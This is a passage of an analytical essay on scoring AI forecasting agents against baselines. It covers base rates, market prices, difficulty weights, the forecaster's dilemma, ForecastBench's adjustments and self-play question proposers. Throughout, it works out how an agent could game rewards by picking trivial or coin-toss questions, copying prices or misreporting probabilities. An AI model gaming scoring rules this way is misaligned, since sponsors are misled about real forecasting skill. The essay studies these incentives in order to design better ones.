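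Summing the scores rewards the agent for answering every question on which it expects any gain. Questions like A and B don't change the expected sum, so an agent with free time has no reason to answer them or to skip them. This holds only if the baseline is a single forecast. Some platforms instead subtract the average of the other members' scores, and Sempere and Lawsen show that a member who knows nothing about a question then does better to copy the crowd's average forecast than to leave it blank. If two other members say 0.2 and 0.8, their Brier scores average 0.34 whatever the outcome. Their average forecast is 0.5, which scores 0.25, so a member who copies it beats the baseline by 0.09 without knowing anything about the question.

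If the sponsor pays a sum but allows only a certain number of questions, the agent picks those with the highest divergence. Effort has a similar effect. If each question takes effort equivalent to 0.1 nats, the agent will answer C and D and ignore A and B, while at 0.4 nats it will answer only D. A bookmaker's margin works in much the same way, since Kelly's gambler places no bets when the track's cut is larger than his advantage on every outcome. Questions seldom take equal effort, though. If C takes a week of research and D an hour in an archive, an agent short of time will compare gains per hour, and C will fall much further behind D.

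### Choosing one's own mistakes

So far the agent's beliefs have been correct. Let q now be the true probability, which may differ from both p and b. The agent's average reward is

q ln(p/b) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − b)] = D(q||b) − D(q||p).

The first term measures how far the baseline is from the truth, and the second measures how far the agent is from it. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) concludes that the growth of a Kelly bettor's capital depends only on whether the bettor or the bookmaker is closer to the true distribution. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) derives a simple approximation for near even odds, in which the growth rate is twice the square of the true edge minus twice the square of the bettor's error. An error as large as the edge therefore eliminates the gain.

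The agent cannot see q, so it chooses questions by D(p||b), which is large whenever the agent and the baseline disagree strongly, whichever of them is wrong. If the baseline is exactly right, with q = b = 0.5, but the agent believes 0.9, the question looks the same to the agent as C, and it expects to gain 0.368 nats. Because D(q||b) is zero and D(q||p) is 0.511, it loses 0.511 nats on average. Under the Brier score, it expects to gain 0.16 but loses 0.16 on average. The agent can lose even when it is right about the direction of the baseline's error. If the true probability is 0.6 and the baseline is 0.5, an agent that says 0.9 loses 0.291 nats on average.

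Selection makes these mistakes more common among the chosen questions than among the agent's beliefs in general. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased. In the paper's example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. An agent searching thousands of questions for its largest disagreement with a good baseline has far more chances to select a large error.

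Suppose the agent believes 0.9 against a baseline of 0.5 on every question it chooses, but only some of these are real Cs and the rest are coin tosses it has misread. Its total gain disappears once about 42 per cent of the questions are misread. It can reduce this risk by reporting a probability closer to the baseline. If it reports 0.7 instead of 0.9, its average loss on a misread coin toss falls from 0.511 to 0.087 nats, while its average gain on a real C falls only from 0.368 to 0.252. The professional gambler Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, did something similar. According to *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), he blended the model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, and staked only a fraction of what Kelly's rule prescribed.

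Grady and colleagues had five language models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with the change in log wealth as the reward. Over five runs each, all five lost money on average, from 8 per cent of their capital for the best to 90 per cent for the worst. The bookmakers' margin of about 5 per cent explains some of the loss, but the models' probabilities also had a worse log loss than the market's on the bets they placed. The historical data contained no Premier League matches for Luton Town, a newly promoted club that had last played in the top division in 1992. In one run, GLM-5 identified its apparent advantage on Luton's matches as an artefact of its own statistics and stopped betting on them, but it kept betting on two other promoted clubs. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly flagged such an advantage as implausible and then bet on it anyway.

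Larger disagreements were not the best bets in prediction markets either. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) simulated bets based on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models. For the three models they highlight for beating the market's Brier score, putting the money on the largest disagreements returned 22 to 30 percentage points less than spreading it over all markets in proportion to the disagreement. They also describe a "brittle" type of forecaster whose bets win much less often as its disagreement with the market grows. A falling win rate alone does not prove error, since even a good bet on a long shot usually loses, but the two models they match to this type, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, also scored worse than the market overall.

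Repeated training on the baseline-relative score would discourage such mistakes. An agent that loses an average of 0.511 nats on each misread coin toss can stop the loss by reporting 0.5 or by choosing other questions, and training rewards both. Often the agent won't be able to tell the misread questions from the ones it has read correctly. If 40 per cent of its choices are misread, the answer is yes for 74 per cent of all the questions it chooses. Reporting 0.9 on every question would then score an average of only 0.017 nats, while reporting 0.74 would score 0.120, so training would push its reports towards 0.74.

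Some evidence suggests that training on proper scores improves a model's forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a model with 14 billion parameters, using the negative Brier score of its forecasts as the reward. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, mentions a model of that size, trained on proper scores, that matched the reported accuracy of larger models and was better calibrated. Subtracting a baseline wouldn't change the best forecast to report on any training question, so it should lead to the same improvement. But the researchers supplied those questions, so the results don't show how a model would learn to choose its own. A model that chooses its questions gets no feedback on the ones it skips, including those where it wrongly agrees with the baseline.

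Training would not discourage D. The agent's 0.99 is correct for D, so the divergence D(q||p) is zero and the agent receives the full 0.637 nats on average. The more reliably it earns that reward, the more strongly training will push it to look up facts that the baseline lacks.

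## How good does the baseline have to be?

Experiment A earned nothing in the last section because its baseline was already 0.99. Finding a separate baseline for every question takes work, so a sponsor might use one half throughout. A would then earn 0.637 nats, the same as D and far more than C's 0.368 nats. Any event that happens 1 per cent of the time would also earn 0.637 nats, since an agent that knows only the rate can say 0.01 and expect ln 2 − H(0.01) = 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637 nats. Mason (2008) points out that a forecaster whose event occurs nearly always or hardly ever will soon notice, and will then easily get a low (good) Brier score.

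Let c be the rate that anybody could look up for some class of questions, and b the baseline that the sponsor uses for all of them. If the agent's probabilities are correct, its average gain over b is

(its average gain over c) + D(c||b).

The second term is the reward for looking up c, and it shrinks quickly as b gets closer to c. With c = 0.01, it is 0.637 nats for a baseline of 0.5, 0.071 for a baseline of 0.1 and 0.003 for a baseline of 0.02. So a baseline that is off by a factor of two removes nearly all the reward here. A baseline of 0.1 leaves enough that answering six such questions, which takes almost no work, still earns more than answering one like C.

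### Two islands

A sponsor who replaces a baseline of one half with the average rate for all questions has the same problem if the questions are unlike each other. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine an ocean planet with two small islands, where nobody can forecast more than each island's climate. They drew each day's maximum temperature from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other. Each forecast used 100 random draws from the same island's distribution, independent of that day's weather, and the share of draws above zero was the forecast probability of a temperature above zero. They simulated 40,000 days on each island for every value of α and computed the Brier skill score in the usual way, against the frequency for both islands together, which is 0.5.

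No forecaster on this planet has any skill, but the skill score rose steadily as the two climates moved apart. When α = 1, the temperature is above zero on 84.1 per cent of days on the warm island and 15.9 per cent on the cold one. A forecaster who always states the local figure has an expected Brier score of 0.841 × 0.159 = 0.134, while the pooled baseline scores 0.25, so the skill score is 1 − 0.134/0.25, or about 0.47. When α = 2, it is 0.91. Under the log score, knowing which island the forecast is for adds 0.256 nats per forecast when α = 1, more than two thirds of the gain from C. Two other common measures of skill rose in the same way. Hamill and Juras add that the unearned credit hides real differences, because good and mediocre forecasts both look nearly perfect once the climates are far enough apart.

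In Hamill and Juras's second experiment, the event was a temperature above 2. Forecasts for the first island were still worthless, while those for the second had a correlation of 0.9 with the weather. Hamill and Juras then widened the spread of temperatures on the second island, so that the event went from occurring on about 3 per cent of its days to 26 per cent. They scored yes-or-no forecasts with the equitable threat score, which allows for lucky hits much as Gilbert proposed. The second island's own score rose from 0.42 to 0.53, but the score for both islands together rose from 0.19 to 0.50. By then more than 98 per cent of the correct warnings were for the second island, so the worthless forecasts for the first had little effect on the combined score.

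In the third example, which uses real weather, Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day, on a grid covering the United States. Pooling the whole country gave an equitable threat score of about 0.415, although most grid points scored well below that. When they sorted the grid points into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group separately and averaged the results, the score was about 0.28. Using more groups made no appreciable difference, which suggests that groups are small enough once dividing them further stops changing the score appreciably.

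Their main remedy, which they also used for the rain, is to calculate a separate baseline and skill score for each climate. A simpler version keeps a single ratio but calculates the baseline's error from each place's own frequency. This brings the score on the first planet down to zero but doesn't correct the uneven weighting in the second experiment. Another option is to change the question so that the right baseline is one half everywhere, for instance by asking whether the temperature will exceed the local median. Whatever the method, they advise checking that a forecaster who knows only the climate scores zero. A sponsor can run the same test by entering a dummy agent that uses only common knowledge.

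Even with the right baselines, the Brier score barely rewards good predictions about rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions at a base rate of 50 per cent and 50 at 5 per cent. Predicting the 5 per cent questions perfectly improves the average score by only 0.024, while cutting the error on the 50 per cent questions from 0.25 to 0.15 improves it by 0.05.

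In slides for a talk on the paper, Hamill and Juras address the objection that the pooled score is correct and simply defines climate as the average of both islands. They reply that one can calculate it that way but shouldn't, because the reader will draw false conclusions about skill. Whether a sponsor should use the pooled score depends on what the sponsor wants to pay for. If nobody knew which island was warmer, finding out would be worth paying for, but only once.

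### From one half to a strong forecaster

The candidates below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest. The order can change with the subject, particularly in the middle.

| Baseline | What it still leaves profitable | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One half for everything | Any event that everyone knows to be rare or common | Nothing |
| Overall base rate | Knowing which kinds of question usually end in yes | A count of past outcomes |
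| Base rate for each kind of question | Knowing the present situation | Records for each kind, and a decision about what the kinds are |
| Persistence (no change since the last observation) | Knowing the long-run average, or seeing a change coming | The latest observation |
| Mix of climatology and persistence | Any other public predictor | Both of the above, and an estimate of how to weight them |
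| Statistical model | Facts and reasoning outside the model's inputs | Data, and somebody to build and maintain the model |
| Crowd or market | Neglected questions, and news since the last price | Enough forecasters or traders on every question |
| Strong AI forecaster | The model's own errors, and facts it lacks | A run on every question, and replacement as models improve |

Meteorologists have mostly used simple baselines. According to EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for forecasters, the baseline is usually a forecast that takes no effort or knowledge to prepare.

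Using the next stronger baseline can change the verdict on a forecaster. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with no access to news or prices. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after the middle of 2025, always forecasting the overall rate of yes gave a Brier score of 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, an improvement of 0.024 to 0.033. Against a baseline of one half, which always scores 0.25, their improvement would have been about twice as large, but more than half of it would have come from the base rate. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234, which is better than the baseline of one half but worse than the base rate. The base-rate forecast is also the same for all nine subjects, from weather to cryptocurrency, so part of the Claude models' gain may come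 from knowing which subjects tend to end in no. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the models with market prices.

A sponsor can correct for this by using a separate base rate for each kind of question, but narrower kinds have fewer past outcomes. If the sponsor estimates the rate c from n past outcomes, an agent that knows c exactly gains c(1 − c)/n per question on average under the Brier score. For an event that happens half the time, the gain is 0.00025 with a thousand past outcomes, but 0.025 with ten, which is about as much as the Claude models gained over the constant.

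Base rates also leave out the current situation. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, generates half its questions from public data. One example, given in *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, asks whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain world record in a month's time. Persistence, which predicts no change, gives the obvious answer that she will, but a base rate for all questions about sport would miss it. The sponsor still has to turn "no change" into a probability below 1, because the log score cannot use a baseline that gives zero probability to something that might happen.

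Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, argues for a baseline that combines the long-run average with the last observed value. Suppose a quantity such as temperature has variance σ², and its successive values have a correlation of r. Always forecasting the average gives a mean squared error of σ², and repeating the last value gives 2(1 − r)σ². The best mixture puts a weight of r on the last value and 1 − r on the average, for an error of (1 − r²)σ². If r is 0.5, the first two methods both have an error of σ² and the mixture has an error of 0.75σ², so anyone who computes the mixture gets a skill score of 0.25 against either of the usual standards. A forecaster with an error of 0.6σ² has a skill score of 0.40 against either standard but only 0.20 against the mixture. Murphy remarks that meteorologists had known for about 30 years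 that the mixture was more accurate, but that this had little if any effect on how they measured skill. Knaff and Landsea's 1997 statistical model for El Niño takes the idea further. It uses climatology, persistence and recent trends, and was built as a "no skill" standard for more sophisticated models to beat.

### Markets and AI forecasters as baselines

A market price includes much of what the public knows, so using it as the baseline can expose forecasts that look good only against a weaker one. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, re-examines the best language-model forecaster from an earlier ForecastBench study. That model saw the market price in its prompt and had a Brier score of 0.109, which is excellent compared with always forecasting one half. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better to copy it. Some models do copy the price.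 Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompts, and GPT-4.5 led the language models on market questions. Subtracting the price's score would remove the reward for copying. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) instead hides the price from the models, after finding that when they could see it, they all converged on the crowd's forecast and did not reliably beat it.

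The strength of a market baseline depends on when the sponsor reads the price. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten language models with web search forecast 150 markets on the Kalshi exchange at five points between opening and close, without showing them the price. Just after the opening, four models beat the market, led by Claude Opus 4.5 with a Brier skill score of 0.17. Just before the close, all ten scored below −0.7. The skill score exaggerates this fall because it divides by the market's own error, which is small by then, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also found that the models did best when the price was near 50 per cent. Claude's skill score was 0.30 when the price was within 10 points of 50 per cent, and −0.69 when it was within 10 points of 0 or 100. An agent free to choose its questions would pick new markets with prices near 50 per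 cent, so a good market baseline can reverse the preference for easy questions.

A stale price is a weaker baseline than a current one. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price that is ten days old when their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of 3,175 resolved questions, found that the old price had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the price on the due date. A sponsor who used the old price as the baseline would reward an agent with 0.0076 points per question for looking up the new one. For comparison, the median of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, beat the due-date price by 0.0173.

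Where there is no market, a small crowd may provide a good enough baseline. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts, all from different people. A tournament that is already running can do this without collecting extra forecasts, but at least a dozen people must be interested in the same question, which is unlikely for an experiment that an agent has just invented. Experts are even harder to recruit. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the benchmark's superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems answer different questions now. Good Judgment sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the comparison, but the difficulty is real, because a sponsor can use experts' forecasts as a baseline only on questions the experts answered.

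An AI forecaster can answer any question at any time, so it can always supply a baseline. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) used GPT-4o because no comparable forecasting system was available. The new system's Brier score of 0.186 was 26 per cent better than always forecasting 50 per cent and 19 per cent better than GPT-4o, so most of its improvement over chance remained when GPT-4o was the baseline. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score of the competing AI systems on each question. That baseline gets stronger as the competitors improve, but weak entrants make it easier to beat.

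### Baselines taken from the scored outcomes

Li and colleagues computed their constant forecast from the outcomes of the questions they were scoring, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of Kalshi markets, does the same. Dividing by such a baseline's score can reward dishonest forecasts in small samples. Even with subtraction, the baseline has an unfair advantage, because it is fitted to outcomes that forecasters could not see in advance. An agent that knows the true rate c and states it on all n questions will score worse than the sample's own frequency by c(1 − c)/n on average. If the sponsor had instead estimated the rate from n earlier outcomes, the agent would beat the baseline by the same amount on average.

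With 1,500 questions the penalty is negligible, but Li and colleagues had only 14 finance questions in the later period. At the overall base rate, the penalty on those would be about 0.015, half of what the Claude models gained in total. Splitting the questions into kinds, as Hamill and Juras recommend, therefore makes it more important to take the base rates from other data. They suggest using a long independent record or, if there isn't one, cross-validation, in which the analyst estimates each base rate without the cases it will be used to score.

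An agent that picks its own questions could also recreate the two-islands case. If half its questions are almost sure to end in yes and half in no, their pooled frequency is one half. An agent that predicts 0.99 for the first half and 0.01 for the second then earns an average of 0.637 nats per question.

### When the baseline is too good

A strong baseline creates the opposite problem. Suppose the agent has done the work in C and correctly believes 0.9, but the sponsor's baseline is better than one half. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a benchmark that subtracts an agent's Brier score from the market's, and show that the result on one question has a variance of

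4q(1 − q)(b − p)²,

where q is the true probability. From this one can work out how many independent questions of the same kind a sponsor needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the agent's advantage, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

| Baseline | Expected log gain (nats) | Expected Brier gain | Questions needed to detect the Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.16 | 14 |
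| 0.7 | 0.116 | 0.04 | 56 |
| 0.8 | 0.037 | 0.01 | 223 |
| 0.85 | 0.011 | 0.0025 | 891 |

Each time the gap between agent and baseline halves, the Brier gain falls to a quarter and the number of questions needed quadruples. If a question takes effort equivalent to 0.1 nats, the agent will stop working on C once the baseline reaches 0.8.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent whose forecasts differ from the market's by 15 points on evenly balanced questions needs about 350 of them to show a gain of 0.02, and 1,392 to show a gain of 0.01. They expect real gains over a busy market to be between 0.01 and 0.03. In their simulation, three artificial agents that had information beyond the price finished about 350 questions with average gains of 0.003 to 0.005, and none was statistically distinguishable from the market.

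Results from real forecasters are similar. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the due-date price, which was more recent than the one in their prompts. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. The superforecasters' gain of 0.0173 comes from 57 questions, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354 before any correction. *AIA Forecaster* reports beating the market price by 0.075 to 0.096. However, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, notes that the system's ForecastBench results come from questions that had already resolved. The system's forecasts on 64 live markets were too few to distinguish its performance from the market's. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) reports that no forecasting leaderboard gives the smallest difference its data can detect.

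A close baseline reduces the noise that arises when agents answer different questions. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), a comparison of seven language models, differences between questions account for 85.2 per cent of the variance in Brier scores and differences between models for 0.5 per cent. Scoring against a forecast that follows each question closely removes much of the variation between questions. In the example above, the standard deviation on each question falls from 0.24 for the agent's raw Brier score to 0.03 for its gain over a baseline of 0.85, but the gain itself shrinks even more.

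If a strong model already predicts 0.9, an agent that reaches 0.9 through its own experiment earns nothing. A sponsor who already trusted the model loses little. But if the sponsor had no reason to trust it until the experiment confirmed its forecast, the agent has provided something useful without being rewarded for it.

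## Does weighting rewards by difficulty do the same job?

Good baselines take work to build, so a sponsor might prefer to pay more for harder questions by multiplying each question's reward by a difficulty weight. The sponsor can fix the weight before the experiment runs, let it depend on the result, or calculate it afterwards from how well other forecasters did. This choice determines whether honest forecasts still earn the highest expected reward.

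### Weights fixed in advance

Suppose the sponsor pays w × S(p, y), where w is a positive weight that depends on neither the result nor the agent's report. An agent who believes q and reports p then expects w × S(p, q), so honest reporting is still optimal under a proper score, as it is with a constant divisor.

The weight has to multiply a positive reward, because a larger weight on a negative log score only increases the penalty on hard questions. The sponsor must therefore add a fixed fee to the score before weighting it. In the table, the fee is 1 nat and the weight is the entropy of the baseline's forecast, which is highest when the forecast probability is one half and close to zero when it is near 0 or 1.

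| Experiment | Fee plus expected log score | Weight | Weighted pay | Log gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, obvious to everyone | 0.944 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0 |
| B, fair coin | 0.307 | 0.693 | 0.213 | 0 |
| C, structure the agent has found | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.468 | 0.368 |
| D, a fact the agent has looked up | 0.944 | 0.693 | 0.654 | 0.637 |

The weight nearly eliminates the reward for A, but the coin toss now pays four times as much as A. Three coin tosses earn more than one experiment like C and take no research. The weight multiplies the whole reward, including the part that anybody could have earned, whereas subtracting the baseline score removes that part. A smaller fee of ln 2 would reduce B's reward to zero, but the sponsor would still pay about 0.1 nats for a forecast of a coin that everybody knows lands heads 80 per cent of the time.

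Weighting doesn't save the sponsor any work either, because the weight in this example comes from the baseline's forecast. A sponsor who has that forecast can subtract the baseline's score instead.

Fixed weights are more useful when applied after subtracting the baseline's score. If the sponsor pays w[S(p, y) − S(b, y)], then A and B earn nothing whatever w is, honest forecasts still maximise expected pay, and the sponsor can set a high w on questions whose answers matter most. The standardised Brier score applies a weight of this kind by dividing by b(1 − b).

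### Weights that depend on the result

A sponsor who wants foresight about rare events may be tempted to pay extra when something unlikely happens and the agent saw it coming. Suppose the sponsor multiplies the log score by 1/b(y), where b(y) is the baseline's probability for the actual outcome. If the baseline gives a dam a 0.01 chance of failing, the weight is 100 if the dam fails and 1.01 if it holds. An agent that believes 0.1 and reports p expects

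0.1 × 100 ln p + 0.9 × 1.01 ln(1 − p) = 10 ln p + 0.909 ln(1 − p).

The expected score is highest at p = 10/10.909, or about 0.92. The honest report of 0.1 has an expected score of −23.1, while reporting 0.92 has an expected score of −3.1. Subtracting the baseline's score before applying the weight doesn't change the best report, because the subtracted term does not contain p. An agent that agrees with the baseline gets its highest expected score by reporting one half, however rare the event.

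Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain the general rule in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and credit it to Gneiting and Ranjan. If a proper score is multiplied by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, forecasters do best by reporting probabilities proportional to w(y) times their true beliefs. They mainly criticize judging forecasters only after a disaster, as when economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 gained a reputation for superior foresight. Judging forecasters this way amounts to a weight of 1 if disaster strikes and 0 otherwise, so they do best by always predicting disaster.

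They demonstrate the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with a variance of 1/3 and noise with a variance of 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and the variance of the noise. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average penalty, so lower is better.

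| Forecaster | Log penalty, all outcomes | Log penalty, highest 5 per cent only | Censored log penalty, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the highest outcomes. This reversal happens only when the outcome is hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small enough, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too.

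Real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011 behaved the same way. In forecasts of the current quarter, a model with changing parameters and volatility beat a simpler one with constant volatility over all quarters, with a log penalty of 0.833 against 1.044. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, its penalty was higher, at 2.016 against 1.626. For inflation, counting only the highest values made all four models look better at forecasting four quarters ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

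Lerch and colleagues advise scoring every case. When forecasts are of quantities, such as rainfall or inflation, a sponsor can still emphasise extreme values by using weighted rules that remain proper. The threshold-weighted ranked probability score treats the forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the value will be at or below each threshold, then adds up their Brier scores with a weight for each threshold. The weights are fixed in advance and don't depend on the result. The censored score in the table's last column applies the log score after grouping together all outcomes outside the range of interest, here those below 1.64. Both rules rank the perfect forecaster first. However, a single yes-or-no question has only one threshold, so the sponsor is again left with one fixed weight for the whole question.

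Even the proper weighted rules were little better at telling good forecasts from bad ones. Lerch and colleagues tested them on samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with frequent extremes, comparing a forecast that partly allowed for those extremes with one that did not. As they raised the threshold, the weighted rules increasingly gave the worse forecast the better score. If no outcome in the sample reaches the threshold, the forecaster who gave such outcomes the least probability gets the best score.

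A sponsor can safely put a higher weight on all questions to which the baseline gave 1 per cent, because selecting cases by the forecast does not cause the dilemma. It is not safe to put a higher weight only on those where the 1 per cent event then occurred.

### Difficulty estimated from other forecasters

Schools have long had to compare pupils who sat different tests. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for that purpose, estimates the pupils' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, a person of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

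1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))),

where d is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how strongly success depends on ability. *An IRT forecasting model* extends the approach to probability forecasts, because a person's average Brier score depends on which events they chose to forecast.

The discrimination parameter, *a*, could help a sponsor recognise coin tosses. Experts do no better than novices at calling a fair coin, so *a* is zero, but it is positive for a hard question that knowledge can answer. A difficulty weight based only on the success rate cannot distinguish the two. However, estimating *a* takes a lot of data. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, a set of conference slides, reports that question parameters were reasonably stable when people repeated a test after a month, but the comparison fixed *a* at 1 because estimating it reliably needs larger samples.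 When an agent has just invented a question, there are no answers from others to use in estimating *a*.

ForecastBench uses a simpler model for its difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Bastani and colleagues introduced the adjustment because the benchmark's forecasters answer different questions, and describe it as giving smaller penalties for errors on hard questions and less credit for success on easy ones. That sounds like a weight, but the method subtracts. On questions generated from public data, it uses a two-way fixed effects model, in which

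Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + error.

A question's effect is high if forecasters did worse on it than they usually do. The benchmark subtracts this effect from each forecaster's Brier score on that question, then averages the results. If everyone forecasts 0.5 on a coin toss, everyone gets a Brier score of 0.25, and nobody gains from the question once its effect is subtracted.

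The main leaderboard, called the tournament board, doesn't use the statistical model for questions from prediction markets. Dominus found from the benchmark's code that the question effect for these questions is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. The adjusted score is therefore exactly a baseline-relative Brier score with the sign reversed. A second board, for models without tools or access to the price, uses fixed effects for market questions too, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to retire it.

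If the institute had multiplied by the market's Brier score instead, it would have recreated the forecaster's dilemma. With a market price of 0.01, the weight would be 0.9801 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0.0001 if it turned out to be no. A forecaster who believed the probability was 0.1 would then get the best expected Brier score by reporting 0.999. When the market's Brier score is subtracted, that forecaster's best report is still 0.1.

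According to Dominus, the institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose abilities it knew. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with ability, compared with 0.81 for scores relative to the other forecasters, 0.78 for a version of the Brier skill score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

The fixed effects model assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to every forecaster's Brier score. It also needs forecasters whose questions overlap. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues could compare them only through other models that shared questions with each. Good Judgment criticizes this extrapolation as part of its complaint about the benchmark, though it calls the adjustment a serious attempt to bridge the gap.

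Using the market's score avoids the overlap problem, but it can still favour certain questions. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rises by one unit from one question to another, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.67. The average forecaster also does best relative to the market when the price is near one half. Their score relative to the market differs by 0.035 points per question between the most and least certain prices, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. The gap is only 0.013 for the stronger forecasters, and correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions hardly changes their lead. But an agent that chose its own questions could exploit the gap.

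Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted these scores to a Brier Index, on which 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. The conversion adds back the average question effect, takes the square root, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* at first claimed that the index was strictly proper because it always improves when the Brier score does. A reader pointed out that on a single question, before any adjustment, the index reduces to 100(1 − |p − y|). This gives a score of 100p after a yes and 100(1 − p) after a no, the same scoring rule that rewarded an agent for claiming certainty in the first section. The institute acknowledged the error and published an addendum arguing that it does not affect the ranking.

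Adding back the average question effect also makes old and new index values hard to compare. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts and their adjusted score had not changed. The index fell because the questions in the pool had become harder on average.

### AI systems that write their own questions

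Several research groups now train language models on questions the models write themselves. A proposer writes the questions and a solver, which may be the same model, tries to answer them. The proposer's reward usually depends on how often the solver succeeds, so it is based on difficulty rather than on comparison with a baseline.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one model in both roles on short Python programs. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples, and a computer checks the answer by running the code. If a share s of the solver's attempts succeed, the proposer receives 1 − s, except that it receives nothing when s is 0 or 1. Zhao and colleagues say this rewards moderate difficulty most, but the formula pays most for the lowest success rate above zero. With eight attempts,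 one success pays 0.875 and four pay 0.5. A very hard question risks having no successes at all, so if each attempt has a chance r of succeeding, the expected reward is

(1 − r) − (1 − r)⁸,

which is highest when r is about 0.26.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the proposer most when half of the solver's answers match its most common answer. The solver answers each mathematics question ten times, and the proposer receives 1 − 2|m − ½|, where m is the share of answers that match the most common one, minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. No program checks the answers, so m measures agreement, not correctness. The solver then trains on the questions with m between 0.3 and 0.7, treating the most common answer as correct.

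A success rate near one half is useful in practice because the usual training method compares a solver's attempts at the same question, and the solver learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. The variance of a single attempt's result is s(1 − s), where s is the success rate, and it is highest when s is one half.

Both systems improved their models without any human-written training questions. Absolute Zero raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent and its coding score from 56.6 to 61.6. R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9. Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from a proposer that had never received the difficulty reward. Those questions raised the 4-billion model's score only to 45.0, so the reward accounts for most of its gain. An 8-billion model rose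 from 48.6 to 52.1 with the proposer that had not received the reward and to 53.7 with the one that had, so most of its gain came without the reward.

With more training, the 4-billion-parameter model lost about 2.5 points in its fourth round, and smaller models started to decline earlier. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaks at 50 per cent, and its final accuracy fell by 2 per cent. They conclude that R-Zero's gains come more from its other components, though they tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

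### Coin tosses, ambiguous questions and filters

A reward that peaks at 50 per cent cannot distinguish between a question the solver could learn to answer and one nobody can answer. Suppose a solver knows only what the baseline knows and answers yes with the baseline's probability. Under R-Zero's formula with many attempts, the proposer would receive a reward of 0.02 for A and the maximum of 1 for each of B, C and D, so the coin toss would be rewarded as much as the discovery. Subtracting a baseline that also assigns a probability of one half would reward C but not the coin toss.

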